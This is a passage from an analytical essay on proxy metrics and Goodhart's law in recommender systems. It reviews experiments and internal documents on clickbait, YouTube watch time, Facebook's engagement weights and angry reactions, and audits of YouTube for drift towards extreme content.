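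Twitter ran a much longer comparison, keeping a random group of users on a chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the group included nearly two million daily active accounts. These users saw about 38% fewer posts per day than users with the ranked feed, according to a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Novelty probably doesn't explain a difference that large years after the change. But the number of posts people see still only measures use, and the ranking was based on more than engagement predictions. The chronological group also had about an 8% higher rate of seeing abusive or nearly abusive posts, which may reflect the quality terms in Twitter's ranking formula. Neither company's test measured effects on creators, who might post differently if everyone had a chronological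 feed.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent Netflix experiment with 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%.

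With stronger optimization, recommendations and plays moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly to moderately popular ones. The sum of the squares of each title's share, a standard index of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it has too little information about a user's interest in other titles. A better recommender can extract more information from the same data and identify users who would prefer less popular titles. The title with the highest score for one person is often not the most popular title overall, so choosing titles at the extreme high end of a personalized score need not concentrate viewing on a few hits.

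The evidence on satisfaction is more mixed. Subscribers with the improved recommender watched 1.3% more titles for a substantial time and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But they rated a slightly smaller share of their plays positively, possibly because better recommendations led them to try extra titles that they liked less. This pattern looks like diminishing returns, with no sign of a reversal.

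In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much engagement depends on the recommender as a whole, using a model of viewing choices fitted to data from two million Netflix users. They calculate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier, and by 12% if it recommended titles by popularity alone. They treat engagement as a strong proxy for retention, but decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users.

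## Clicks and clickbait

People decide whether to click before they see the content. They see only a headline and perhaps a picture in a news feed, or a title and a thumbnail on a video site. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, call these exposure features and distinguish them from content features, which users see only after clicking.

Clicks are a reasonable proxy for value when headlines describe their articles fairly. Someone who clicks on "Rail unions end strike after pay deal" probably wants to know about the strike, and the article probably tells them. Clickbait breaks this connection. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, a Facebook announcement, define it as a link whose headline encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, describe the two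 criteria Facebook later used. A headline is clickbait if it withholds information that readers need to understand what the article is about, or if it exaggerates and so creates misleading expectations. An example they give of the first is a headline about someone falling on the red carpet that doesn't name the person. An example of the second is a headline claiming that apples are bad for you, when the truth is that eating too many every day is.

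Withholding information works because people want to fill gaps in what they know. In two experiments published in 2026, *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* tested people on the chapters of an article and then let them read or skip each one. Some participants first saw how much of a chapter's test they had got wrong, and those who learned that they had answered only a third of the questions correctly were more likely to read the chapter than people who saw no result. There is nothing wrong with this curiosity if the article satisfies it, but a publisher can create the same gap by leaving the main fact out of a headline, even when that fact is dull.

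### The Upworthy experiments

The best evidence on which headlines attract clicks comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising ones by showing each visitor one at random. The Upworthy Research Archive holds the results of these tests from January 2013 to April 2015.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of the tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it. The click rate was below 6% for 99% of headlines, and the most successful reached 14.89%. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes,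 so one negative word would take the average headline from 1.39% to about 1.42%. A separate analysis of the archive, *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, also found that negative emotion words went with more clicks, as did longer headlines and more general wording.

Robertson and colleagues report no level at which further negative words stopped attracting clicks. When they added squared terms to their model as a robustness check, negative language still had a dominant effect. Click rates fell steeply over Upworthy's life, by far more than any feature of the wording could explain, and they suggest that the style worked best while it was new. If so, the decline reflects a change over time, which can happen at every level of the proxy.

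Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, did find a bend. They scored each headline for concreteness by averaging existing ratings of its words, on a scale up to 5, where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. Names of people, places and organizations counted as 5. The headline scores correlated at 0.61 with the judgments of 176 human raters. They compared headlines for the same story with the same picture, in 8,977 tests.

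The effect of concreteness on clicks depended on how concrete the headlines in a test were on average. In tests with the vaguest headlines, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In tests with the most concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. Based on the model's coefficients, the effect reverses at an average concreteness of about 2.9. Making headlines more concrete significantly raised clicks in 8.7% of tests and significantly lowered them in 50.9%, so Upworthy's headlines were much more often too specific to maximize clicks than too vague. This may partly reflect the tastes of people who visited a site known for vague headlines.

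The bend helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results from comparisons of curiosity headlines with plain summaries, of which two favored curiosity, three favored summaries and four found no clear difference. But the curve relates clicks to concreteness, a feature of the headline, whereas extremal Goodhart concerns the relation between clicks and value. Neither Upworthy study measured what readers thought of the articles. A publisher that maximized clicks would eventually stop removing detail, because very vague headlines lose clicks, but readers might have become dissatisfied well before then.

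The experiments show that clicks can rise without any improvement in the content, since all the headlines in a test led to the same article. Four headlines for one story about cannabis, for example, had click rates from 0.58% to 0.94%, so the most-clicked headline drew over 50% more readers than the least-clicked. By Garrabrant's test, this is closer to causal than to extremal Goodhart, because changing the headline raises the proxy without changing what readers get after they click. The extra readers still benefit if the article is good. The harm comes when the winning headline promises something the article doesn't contain.

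Language models make this kind of optimization easier. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system with one control that steers rewritten headlines towards engagement and another that steers them away from clickbait. With the clickbait control off, the rewrites tended to use curiosity gaps, exaggeration, emotional triggers and provocative questions. For example, the system turned a neutral headline about the footballer Harry Kane breaking a personal record into a question about what was behind his "remarkable milestone". An editor at Upworthy had about 25 candidate headlines, but a publisher with a language model could generate thousands. Selecting from a larger pool pushes further into the tail.

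### Satisfaction after the click

Measuring how clicks relate to value requires asking people about an article after they have read it. *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (2018) did this in a laboratory study of people reading news on phones. Clicks did not align with readers' preferences. Those preferences changed frequently during reading, and the changes were closely related to the quality of the news.

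In *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), three experts labeled articles from a commercial Chinese news feed as high or low quality. Then 32 participants browsed lists of 15 articles, balanced for topic and position. Whenever participants clicked on an article, they rated how much they expected to like it on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated it again after reading it.

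Participants clicked on 36% of the low-quality articles they saw and 31% of the high-quality ones. The gap was wider in a week of logs from the live service, where the average click rate was 15.4% for the same low-quality articles and 8.4% for the high-quality ones. Reading the low-quality articles lowered people's opinion of them. On the topics that interested them most, participants expected to rate these articles 3.5 but rated them 3.0. Their ratings of high-quality articles hardly changed, from 3.9 to 3.8.

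Outside assessors also found the titles of low-quality articles more persuasive, rating them 2.2 on average on a four-point scale, against 1.6. The study's design partly produces this result, because the experts counted exaggerated or incomplete headlines as a sign of low quality. The drop in ratings after reading is more informative because it comes from the readers themselves.

Wang and colleagues studied a much larger dataset from TikTok, with about 1.5 million clicks on 34,756 videos. They counted a click as satisfied if the user gave the video a thumbs-up, saved it as a favorite or watched it to the end. Only 39% of clicks met this standard, and for over 60% of videos, fewer than half did. The gap between clicks and satisfaction therefore extended beyond a few extreme items. But many people never give a thumbs-up to videos they enjoy, so this measure probably overstates dissatisfaction.

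### One class of items or a break in the tail

These studies compare good articles with bad ones, or count how many clicks end well. They don't plot satisfaction against click rate to check whether the relation weakens at some point. Even such a plot could be misread, because a single class of misleading items can bend the curve at the highest click rates even if the relation between clicks and satisfaction stays the same within each class.

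Suppose that 10% of the articles in a feed are clickbait. Ordinary articles have click rates spread normally around 8%, and clickbait has click rates spread normally around 15%, both with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Within each class, more clicks go with more satisfaction. If M is the click rate in percent, the share of readers who are glad they clicked is:

Ordinary articles: 50 + 2M  
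Clickbait: 20 + 2M

The table shows what an analyst would see without knowing which articles were clickbait.

| Click rate | Share of articles that are clickbait | Readers glad they clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 66% |
| 12% | 14% | 70% |
| 14% | 44% | 65% |
| 16% | 79% | 58% |
| 18% | 95% | 58% |
| 20% | 99% | 60% |

Satisfaction rises with click rate, drops between click rates of 12% and 16%, and later starts to rise again. Across all articles, the correlation between click rate and satisfaction is still positive, at 0.28. But a system that picked the top 1% of articles by click rate would show almost only clickbait.

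This pattern meets the three conditions for an extremal failure: click rate is a good proxy for satisfaction among everyday articles, selection leads readers to articles with high click rates that used to be rare, and the proxy is worse for those articles. Still, the best remedy is to identify and remove the clickbait, which would leave satisfaction rising with click rate across the whole range. Refusing to show anything with a click rate above 12% would also remove the most satisfying ordinary articles.

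Wang and colleagues have some similar evidence. They tested several recommenders on held-out clicks that had ended in satisfaction. A method that made heavily clicked items less likely to be recommended found 6% fewer of these satisfied clicks in its top ten on TikTok, and 18% fewer on a news dataset, than the ordinary recommender did. Another method worked better. It uses the title or caption alone to estimate how attractive an item would be, then subtracts this estimate from the item's overall score. An item with an exciting title and dull content loses most of its score, while a popular item with good content keeps more of it. This method found 10% more satisfied clicks on TikTok and 7% more on the news dataset. The tests used past data, so they can't show how live users would have reacted.

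Most of the evidence on clickbait therefore shows that clicks are a poor proxy for one class of items. Readers in the study by Lu and colleagues liked the high-quality articles about as much as they had expected to, so the evidence doesn't show that clicks were a bad proxy throughout. There is little direct evidence that clicks stop tracking value at the highest click rates. The closest is the internal Facebook analysis of posts with very high reach, which measured neither clicks nor readers' own satisfaction. Such a break is still plausible, because low-quality articles had nearly twice the click rate of others in the live logs, and any system that ranks by clicks will concentrate them at the top.

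### Facebook's changes of 2014 and 2016

In 2014, El-Arini and Tang of Facebook explained that clickbait posts got many clicks, so the system showed them to more people and placed them higher in the feed. But when the company asked users what they preferred, 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the full article.

Facebook added two signals to its ranking. One was how long people spent away from the site after clicking a link. If they came straight back, they probably hadn't found what they wanted. The other was how many people clicked compared with how many liked, commented on or shared the post. Many clicks with little discussion suggested that the article had disappointed readers. Both signals use what people do after clicking, when they have seen the content.

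*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) argues that measuring reading time largely solved the problem and that Upworthy's business collapsed as a result, with its audience down to 20 million visitors in November 2014. But it dates Facebook's change to November 2013, nine months before El-Arini and Tang announced the time-away signal, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the signal caused. Visitors to Upworthy's own site also clicked on its headlines less over time, which Facebook's ranking doesn't directly explain.

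Writing for Facebook in 2016, Peysakhovich and Hendrix said that the earlier update had helped, but that some publishers still relied on clickbait and users still complained about it. The company then targeted the headlines themselves. Staff classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information or exaggerated, and engineers built a system that identified phrases common in clickbait but not elsewhere, much as a spam filter does. Facebook lowered the position of links from websites and pages that consistently posted such headlines, and lifted the penalty if they stopped.

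A phrase filter can demote clickbait whatever its click rate, so it suits a problem that comes from one class of items. But publishers can learn to write clickbait in other words. Neither announcement gives figures for how much clickbait users saw before and after, but when Facebook later removed the penalty for some users as part of a wider test, their activity rose at first and then ended up lower.

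### YouTube's move to watch time

YouTube had already replaced its metric in 2012. Until then, its search results and suggestions favored videos that attracted views. In a post to creators that year, YouTube acknowledged that this had rewarded getting clicks over keeping people engaged, and joked about "cleavage thumbnails". The new system favored videos that increased the total time a person spent watching, including time spent on videos they watched afterwards.

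Views fell by 20% immediately, according to YouTube's later account. The company accepted the drop because it thought giving viewers more value was more important. Some of the lost views may have been mistaken clicks like the tennis fan's. Viewers also need fewer clicks when a system finds the right video sooner, so the old proxy could fall even as the service improved for them. Watch time rose at once and kept rising as the company made further changes.

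The effect on retention is less well documented. Cunningham and colleagues report that the change reduced clicks in the short term and increased retention in the long term, but the YouTube account they cite gives no figure for retention. According to Business Insider, Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the change, worried about the drop in views until data showed that as many people as before were visiting the site and that watch time was growing significantly. Stable visitor numbers are consistent with a later gain in retention but don't demonstrate one. The same article reports that average watch time rose from one minute to four within a year, though other changes to the site that year could also have contributed.

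### Watch time at its own extreme

Watch time is harder than clicks to inflate with a misleading thumbnail, because disappointed viewers leave. But using it as a measure of value means assuming that more viewing is better. That is reasonable when comparing 20 minutes of tennis highlights with a few seconds of the wrong video, but much less so when comparing four hours of viewing with three.

Suppose that each of the first two hours a person watches in an evening is worth 1 to them, and that each hour after that has a net value of -1 because they lose sleep. Nine people watch for one hour and a tenth watches for three. Together they watch for 12 hours, and the total value is 10. One change to the recommender gets everyone to watch for six more minutes. Total watch time rises to 13 hours and total value to 10.8. A different change gets only the heaviest viewer to watch for another hour. Total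 watch time again rises to 13 hours, but total value falls to 9. A company that looked only at watch time would consider the two changes equally good.

YouTube later described this problem, writing that "not all watchtime is equal" and giving the example of staying up late to watch random videos instead of learning a language or improving one's cooking. The company therefore began to survey viewers about individual videos and to count "valued watch time", which includes only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube's account doesn't break the ratings down by how long people watched, so it doesn't show whether regret is concentrated in the longest sessions or spread across all of them.

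There is firmer evidence that short-run watch time can be a poor predictor even of long-run watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-like videos. People were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than a holdout group without the change. YouTube would probably have rejected the change after a test of one or two weeks, the usual length for a launch decision, even though it eventually increased watch time. As with clickbait, though, the evidence concerns a class of videos and doesn't show what happens at the highest levels of watch time.

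Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working with new measures of success, but the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

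## Reactions, comments and shares: Facebook's engagement score

By late 2017 Facebook's users were watching plenty of video, but comments, likes and reshares had fallen through the year, and personal posts had been declining for much longer. The company feared that people would eventually leave, so it built a new proxy out of reactions, comments and shares. Most of what outsiders know about this proxy comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

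Facebook staff were unsure why people were interacting less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a data scientist who wrote that teams "never really figured out why", though they suspected professionally made video was partly responsible. In a May 2018 presentation described in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), an employee attributed part of the decline to ranking. The employee argued that people have little reason not to add friends they have little in common with, because a ranked feed rarely shows them those friends' posts. They end up with many friends they hardly know and share fewer personal things. Other employees disagreed with this explanation.

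### How Facebook scored an interaction

In 2017, Facebook's ranking system began treating each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as worth five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so indicated a stronger impression. The company said publicly that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

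In January 2018 Facebook reorganized the feed around a metric called meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching video. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
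|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger would therefore earn 9 points instead of 30.

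Staff measured their success in these points, and the feed ranked posts higher if they would produce more of them. A rise in points therefore couldn't reveal a fault in the points themselves.

Facebook had settled on the scale in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used results from experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to predict how much more their authors would post.

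Both methods focus on the people who give and receive feedback, so they reveal little about a post's value to everyone else who sees it. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document describing the process doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The score gave an insulting comment the same 30 points as a congratulatory one of the same length.

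### What the metric achieved

The metric slowed the decline it was built to address. Tests in August 2018 found that comments were falling less steeply and that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Reports conflict on whether people spent more or less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz say they spent less, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note that Metz describes lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose.

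The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout comparison in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Other measures, including whether the feed was relevant and showed people who mattered to the user, changed little or not at all. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

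Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. The holdout is better evidence of what the ranking change did, because opinions of Facebook could have fallen that summer for other reasons. But an average over all users can hide a large effect on a few of them, and small effects on satisfaction are hard to detect even in very large samples.

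The metric worked better in some places than in others. By April 2018, staff had found that it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September, the company was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that the metric was no longer an effective way to get people to open Facebook more often.

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled to attract readers. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes from the same people.

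BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an obvious interest in complaining. But that November, an internal Facebook analysis found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. Political parties in several countries also complained. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from 50% negative to 80%, though the party may have preferred to blame Facebook for its own choice.

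Facebook had tested the metric at several strengths on a subset of users before launch. Like the tests of chronological feeds, these tests couldn't show how publishers and political parties would respond once the change reached everyone.

The company defended its decision in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in the fall of 2021. The memo attributes the change to research on well-being and concedes that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It also argues that one platform's ranking can't explain polarization, which had been rising in the United States for decades before social media. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls Facebook the main cause of polarization, but it doesn't settle whether people saw more angry posts because of the metric.

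### The angry reaction

A Facebook employee had warned about the emoji weights. Favoring "controversial" posts, including those that make people angry, could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", the employee wrote, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

An angry reaction was ambiguous from the start. Zuckerberg once publicly told a user that people could use it to show they disliked something, but the ranking system responded by showing them more of the same.

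In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction from five likes to four. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on toxic political posts, low-quality news and misinformation about politics and health. Other research that year found that political figures were exploiting the angry reaction. In April 2019 the company introduced a demotion for posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but the documents Merrill and Oremus saw don't make clear where it applied or what effect it had.

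From July 2019, staff proposed cutting the value of several emoji reactions to that of a like or to zero. "Wow" and "haha" were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. A later proposal would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer. One employee argued that changing the weights would be easier than trying to identify toxic comments. At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to apply such changes worldwide, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. The idea came up again later that year, along with a suggestion to remove the angry button, but the weights stayed the same.

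Two employees gave good reasons for caution. One called anger a "core human emotion", and the other pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Someone who reacts angrily to a report of police taking bribes may still be very glad to have seen it.

In 2020, after further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Staff had also considered 0.5 for "angry". According to a planning document quoted by Metz, they asked the communications department which figure would be more "externally defendable".

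After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. This suggests that Facebook could reduce harmful content without reducing activity, at least by changing this weight. But the company changed other parts of the formula at about the same time, so the change to the angry weight may not explain all of the improvement. For instance, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes and were a common way to game the feed.

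In October 2021 a spokesperson said that the weight on angry reactions was still zero and that Facebook was still reducing the reach of posts with a disproportionate number of them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. Some people did exploit this one, but when angry reactions counted toward the score, a post that infuriated its readers would have benefited even if its author didn't know about the weight.

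### How one bad ingredient can bend the curve

Angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, there were 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At four points each, angry reactions supplied under 2% of the points from those three sources. They could hardly affect an average post's score but could dominate the score of a post that many people hated.

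Suppose each like adds one unit to a post's value and each angry reaction subtracts one, while the score counts a like as 1 and an angry reaction as 5.

| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 100 | 2 | 110 | 98 |
| Wedding photo | 200 | 4 | 220 | 196 |
| False rumor | 100 | 100 | 600 | 0 |

Value rises with score across the two photos, but the post with the highest score is worthless, so a plot of value against score would bend. Yet an angry reaction lowers value by the same amount on every post, so its weight was wrong at low scores too. Setting that weight to zero puts the wedding photo on top with a score of 200 and leaves the other two posts at 100.

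Comments might track value only up to a point. Suppose the first 50 comments on a post are conversation and each adds one unit of value, while all later comments are quarrels and each subtracts one. A post with 40 comments is worth 40 units, and a post with 90 is worth 10. Giving comments a weight of zero would discard a useful signal in this case, and the network would do better to count only the first 50.

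The angry-reaction findings fit the first example better. Facebook's staff found that the reaction was more common on bad posts, and didn't report a number below which it was a good sign. Removing it from the score apparently didn't reduce activity. Their findings about comments are less clear, because the analysis of publishers' posts covered how negative the comments were, not how many there were.

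### Evidence from the most widely seen posts

Showing that the engagement score stops tracking value at its highest levels requires comparing posts across a range of scores. Facebook's 2020 survey, which asked whether posts were good or bad for the world, came close to making this comparison. It found that the posts with the highest reach were rated worse than average.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted them. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesperson said that the company never decided on a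 change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. Unlike the cut to the angry weight, the stronger demotion made people open Facebook less often, so at least some of the posts it demoted were helping to bring people back.

The survey finding is suggestive, but it only compares the top 1–2% of posts with the average, so it doesn't show whether ratings drop only among the most-seen posts or fall steadily as reach increases. As with clickbait, a change in the mix of posts could also explain the result. A post seen by millions is more likely to be about politics than about someone's new baby, and few people would call a baby photo bad for the world. To rule this out, an analyst would have to compare posts of the same type at different levels of reach.

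The choice of question may also have shaped the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that former employees have claimed Facebook chose the question because its answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

A 2019 analysis used predicted engagement, which is closer to what the feed ranked by. Posts with higher predictions were significantly more likely to be rated low quality on Facebook's internal scale. The finding doesn't show whether or where this decline in quality steepened. Staff from other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues about similar trends, which didn't appear everywhere and were often stronger for political and health content. Users may also value posts that score poorly on a quality scale.

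Between 60% and 80% of the 20 most-viewed posts in Facebook's reports for 2021 and 2022 failed at least one basic check, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied its content. Without the failure rate for ordinary posts, though, it's impossible to tell whether the most-viewed posts were worse.

Reshares provide better evidence of a bend. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues reported that the negative relation between sharing and quality was especially strong for posts with long chains of reshares. A change of regime would produce roughly this pattern. A plausible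 reason for it is that, after several reshares, the reader still knows whoever passed the post on but does not know who made it. However, the participants gave no figures for chains of different lengths, and chain length is only one contributor to a post's score.

Facebook's formula gave a post extra credit for the comments and shares it was expected to get further down a chain of reshares. Reducing that credit for political and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and the company made the change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to a test but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Facebook would therefore correct the metric only if doing so didn't lower it much, which is hard to achieve if the metric counts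 the wrong things. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

### Instagram Reels

In March 2026 the BBC published an investigation by Marianna Spring and Mike Radford into TikTok and Meta, Facebook's parent company. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave them dozens of internal documents. One compared comments on Instagram's main feed with those on Reels, the short-video service Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent on Reels, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7% more.

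These figures compare two products that differ in many ways besides ranking. They don't show whether comments get worse as a video's score rises, or which part of the score might be responsible. Another internal study describes the faulty inference more specifically: posts that outrage people get disproportionate engagement, and "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it".

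Some of the investigation concerns deliberate choices. A former Meta engineer said senior management told his team to stop limiting "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, because the company was losing to TikTok and its share price was down. If he is right, managers knew that engagement no longer matched users' interests and chose engagement anyway, so improving the metric would not have prevented the decision. Meta replied that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong" and pointed to its investment in safety and its special accounts for teenagers.

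The documents are older than the headlines suggest. Motyl's work on ranking experiments ended in 2023, and an internal study comparing Facebook's feed to fast food appears to be the November 2018 memo on negative comments that Metz quoted in 2021.

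## Do recommenders drift towards extreme content?

Facebook's documents record what its staff learned about their own ranking score. Outside researchers have mostly tested the broader claim that recommenders optimized for engagement lead people towards more extreme material than they would choose for themselves. The main evidence comes from YouTube, from X (Twitter until July 2023) and from experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram.

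In these studies, "extreme" usually means far from the political center, not at the top of the ranking scores. A white supremacist's video may score near zero for almost every viewer, while football highlights score near the top. Drift towards extreme content is a case of extremal Goodhart only if the highest-scoring items tend to be politically extreme and people value them less than their scores suggest.

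The claim also mixes up drift, amplification and demand. Drift means that a person's viewing becomes more extreme over time. Amplification means that a feed contains more extreme material at a given moment than an alternative feed would. Demand means that people look for extreme material and would find it without recommendations.

Suppose that fringe channels supply 10% of what someone watches in January and 30% in June, while 20% of the recommender's suggestions are fringe throughout. The suggestions are more extreme than the person's viewing in January but less extreme than their viewing in June, so the recommender may have started the drift and later slowed it. Or a friend may have told the person about the channels. The person's viewing history alone isn't enough to determine what caused the drift.

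### Audits of YouTube

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for drift in 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels. Besides ordinary media channels, they studied three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects. The Alt-lite entertains white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the Alt-right openly promotes them. Of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018, roughly 40% had earlier commented only on videos from the two milder communities. No more than 6% had come from the media channels.

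These figures describe where Alt-right commenters came from. Most people in the milder communities didn't go on to comment on Alt-right videos. Among those who commented only on Alt-lite channels in 2017, about 12% did. Comments also can't show what led someone to a video.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who clicked on them at random. Simulated viewers who started from an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations the figure was about 0.05%, which is probably too high for the channels they tracked, because the simulation ignored the more than 75% of recommendations that led to other videos. But the recommendations weren't personalized, so a real viewer with a history of watching Alt-lite videos might have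 seen quite different ones.

Records of real viewing suggest that people watch extreme content because they seek it out. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2021 study of Americans' web browsing by Homa Hosseinmardi and other researchers. The study found that, on average, people didn't watch more radical content over time or as a session went on, and those who watched it on YouTube tended to view it elsewhere too. Many viewers arrived through links on other sites.

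A 2023 study by Annie Chen and colleagues used browser plugins to study a national sample. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes the study's main findings: few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to hold hostile sexist attitudes and usually already subscribed to the channels. A subscription shows that someone wants a channel's videos now, but a recommendation may have first introduced them to it.

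For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues had automated accounts watch politically slanted videos, then scored each video YouTube recommended to them from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As the accounts followed a trail of recommendations, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right ones. The recommendations were strongly slanted from the start and became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed them.

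### Why the audits disagree

The audits used different kinds of viewers and made different comparisons. *Systematic review*, a survey of 23 studies of YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, didn't pool their results because the designs and outcome measures varied too much.

An automated account with no viewing history gets unpersonalized recommendations. Two audits using such accounts found that 5% and 16% of recommendation paths, respectively, led from moderate to extreme channels. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that these figures are probably too low, because a real viewer's clicks affect later recommendations. Researchers can restore that feedback by training the accounts on a viewing history, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that this history can be far more extreme than any real person's. Real users' browsing records avoid this problem but omit the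 recommendations people ignored.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared people's viewing with what the same people would have watched under a different rule for choosing videos, which none of these designs does. They used the histories of 125 viewers, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, because histories dominated by far-right news made up only 1.12% of the full sample. For each viewer, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one played the first video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

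The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the accounts that copied real people. The difference was small for centrists and greatest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, and it didn't noticeably change over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

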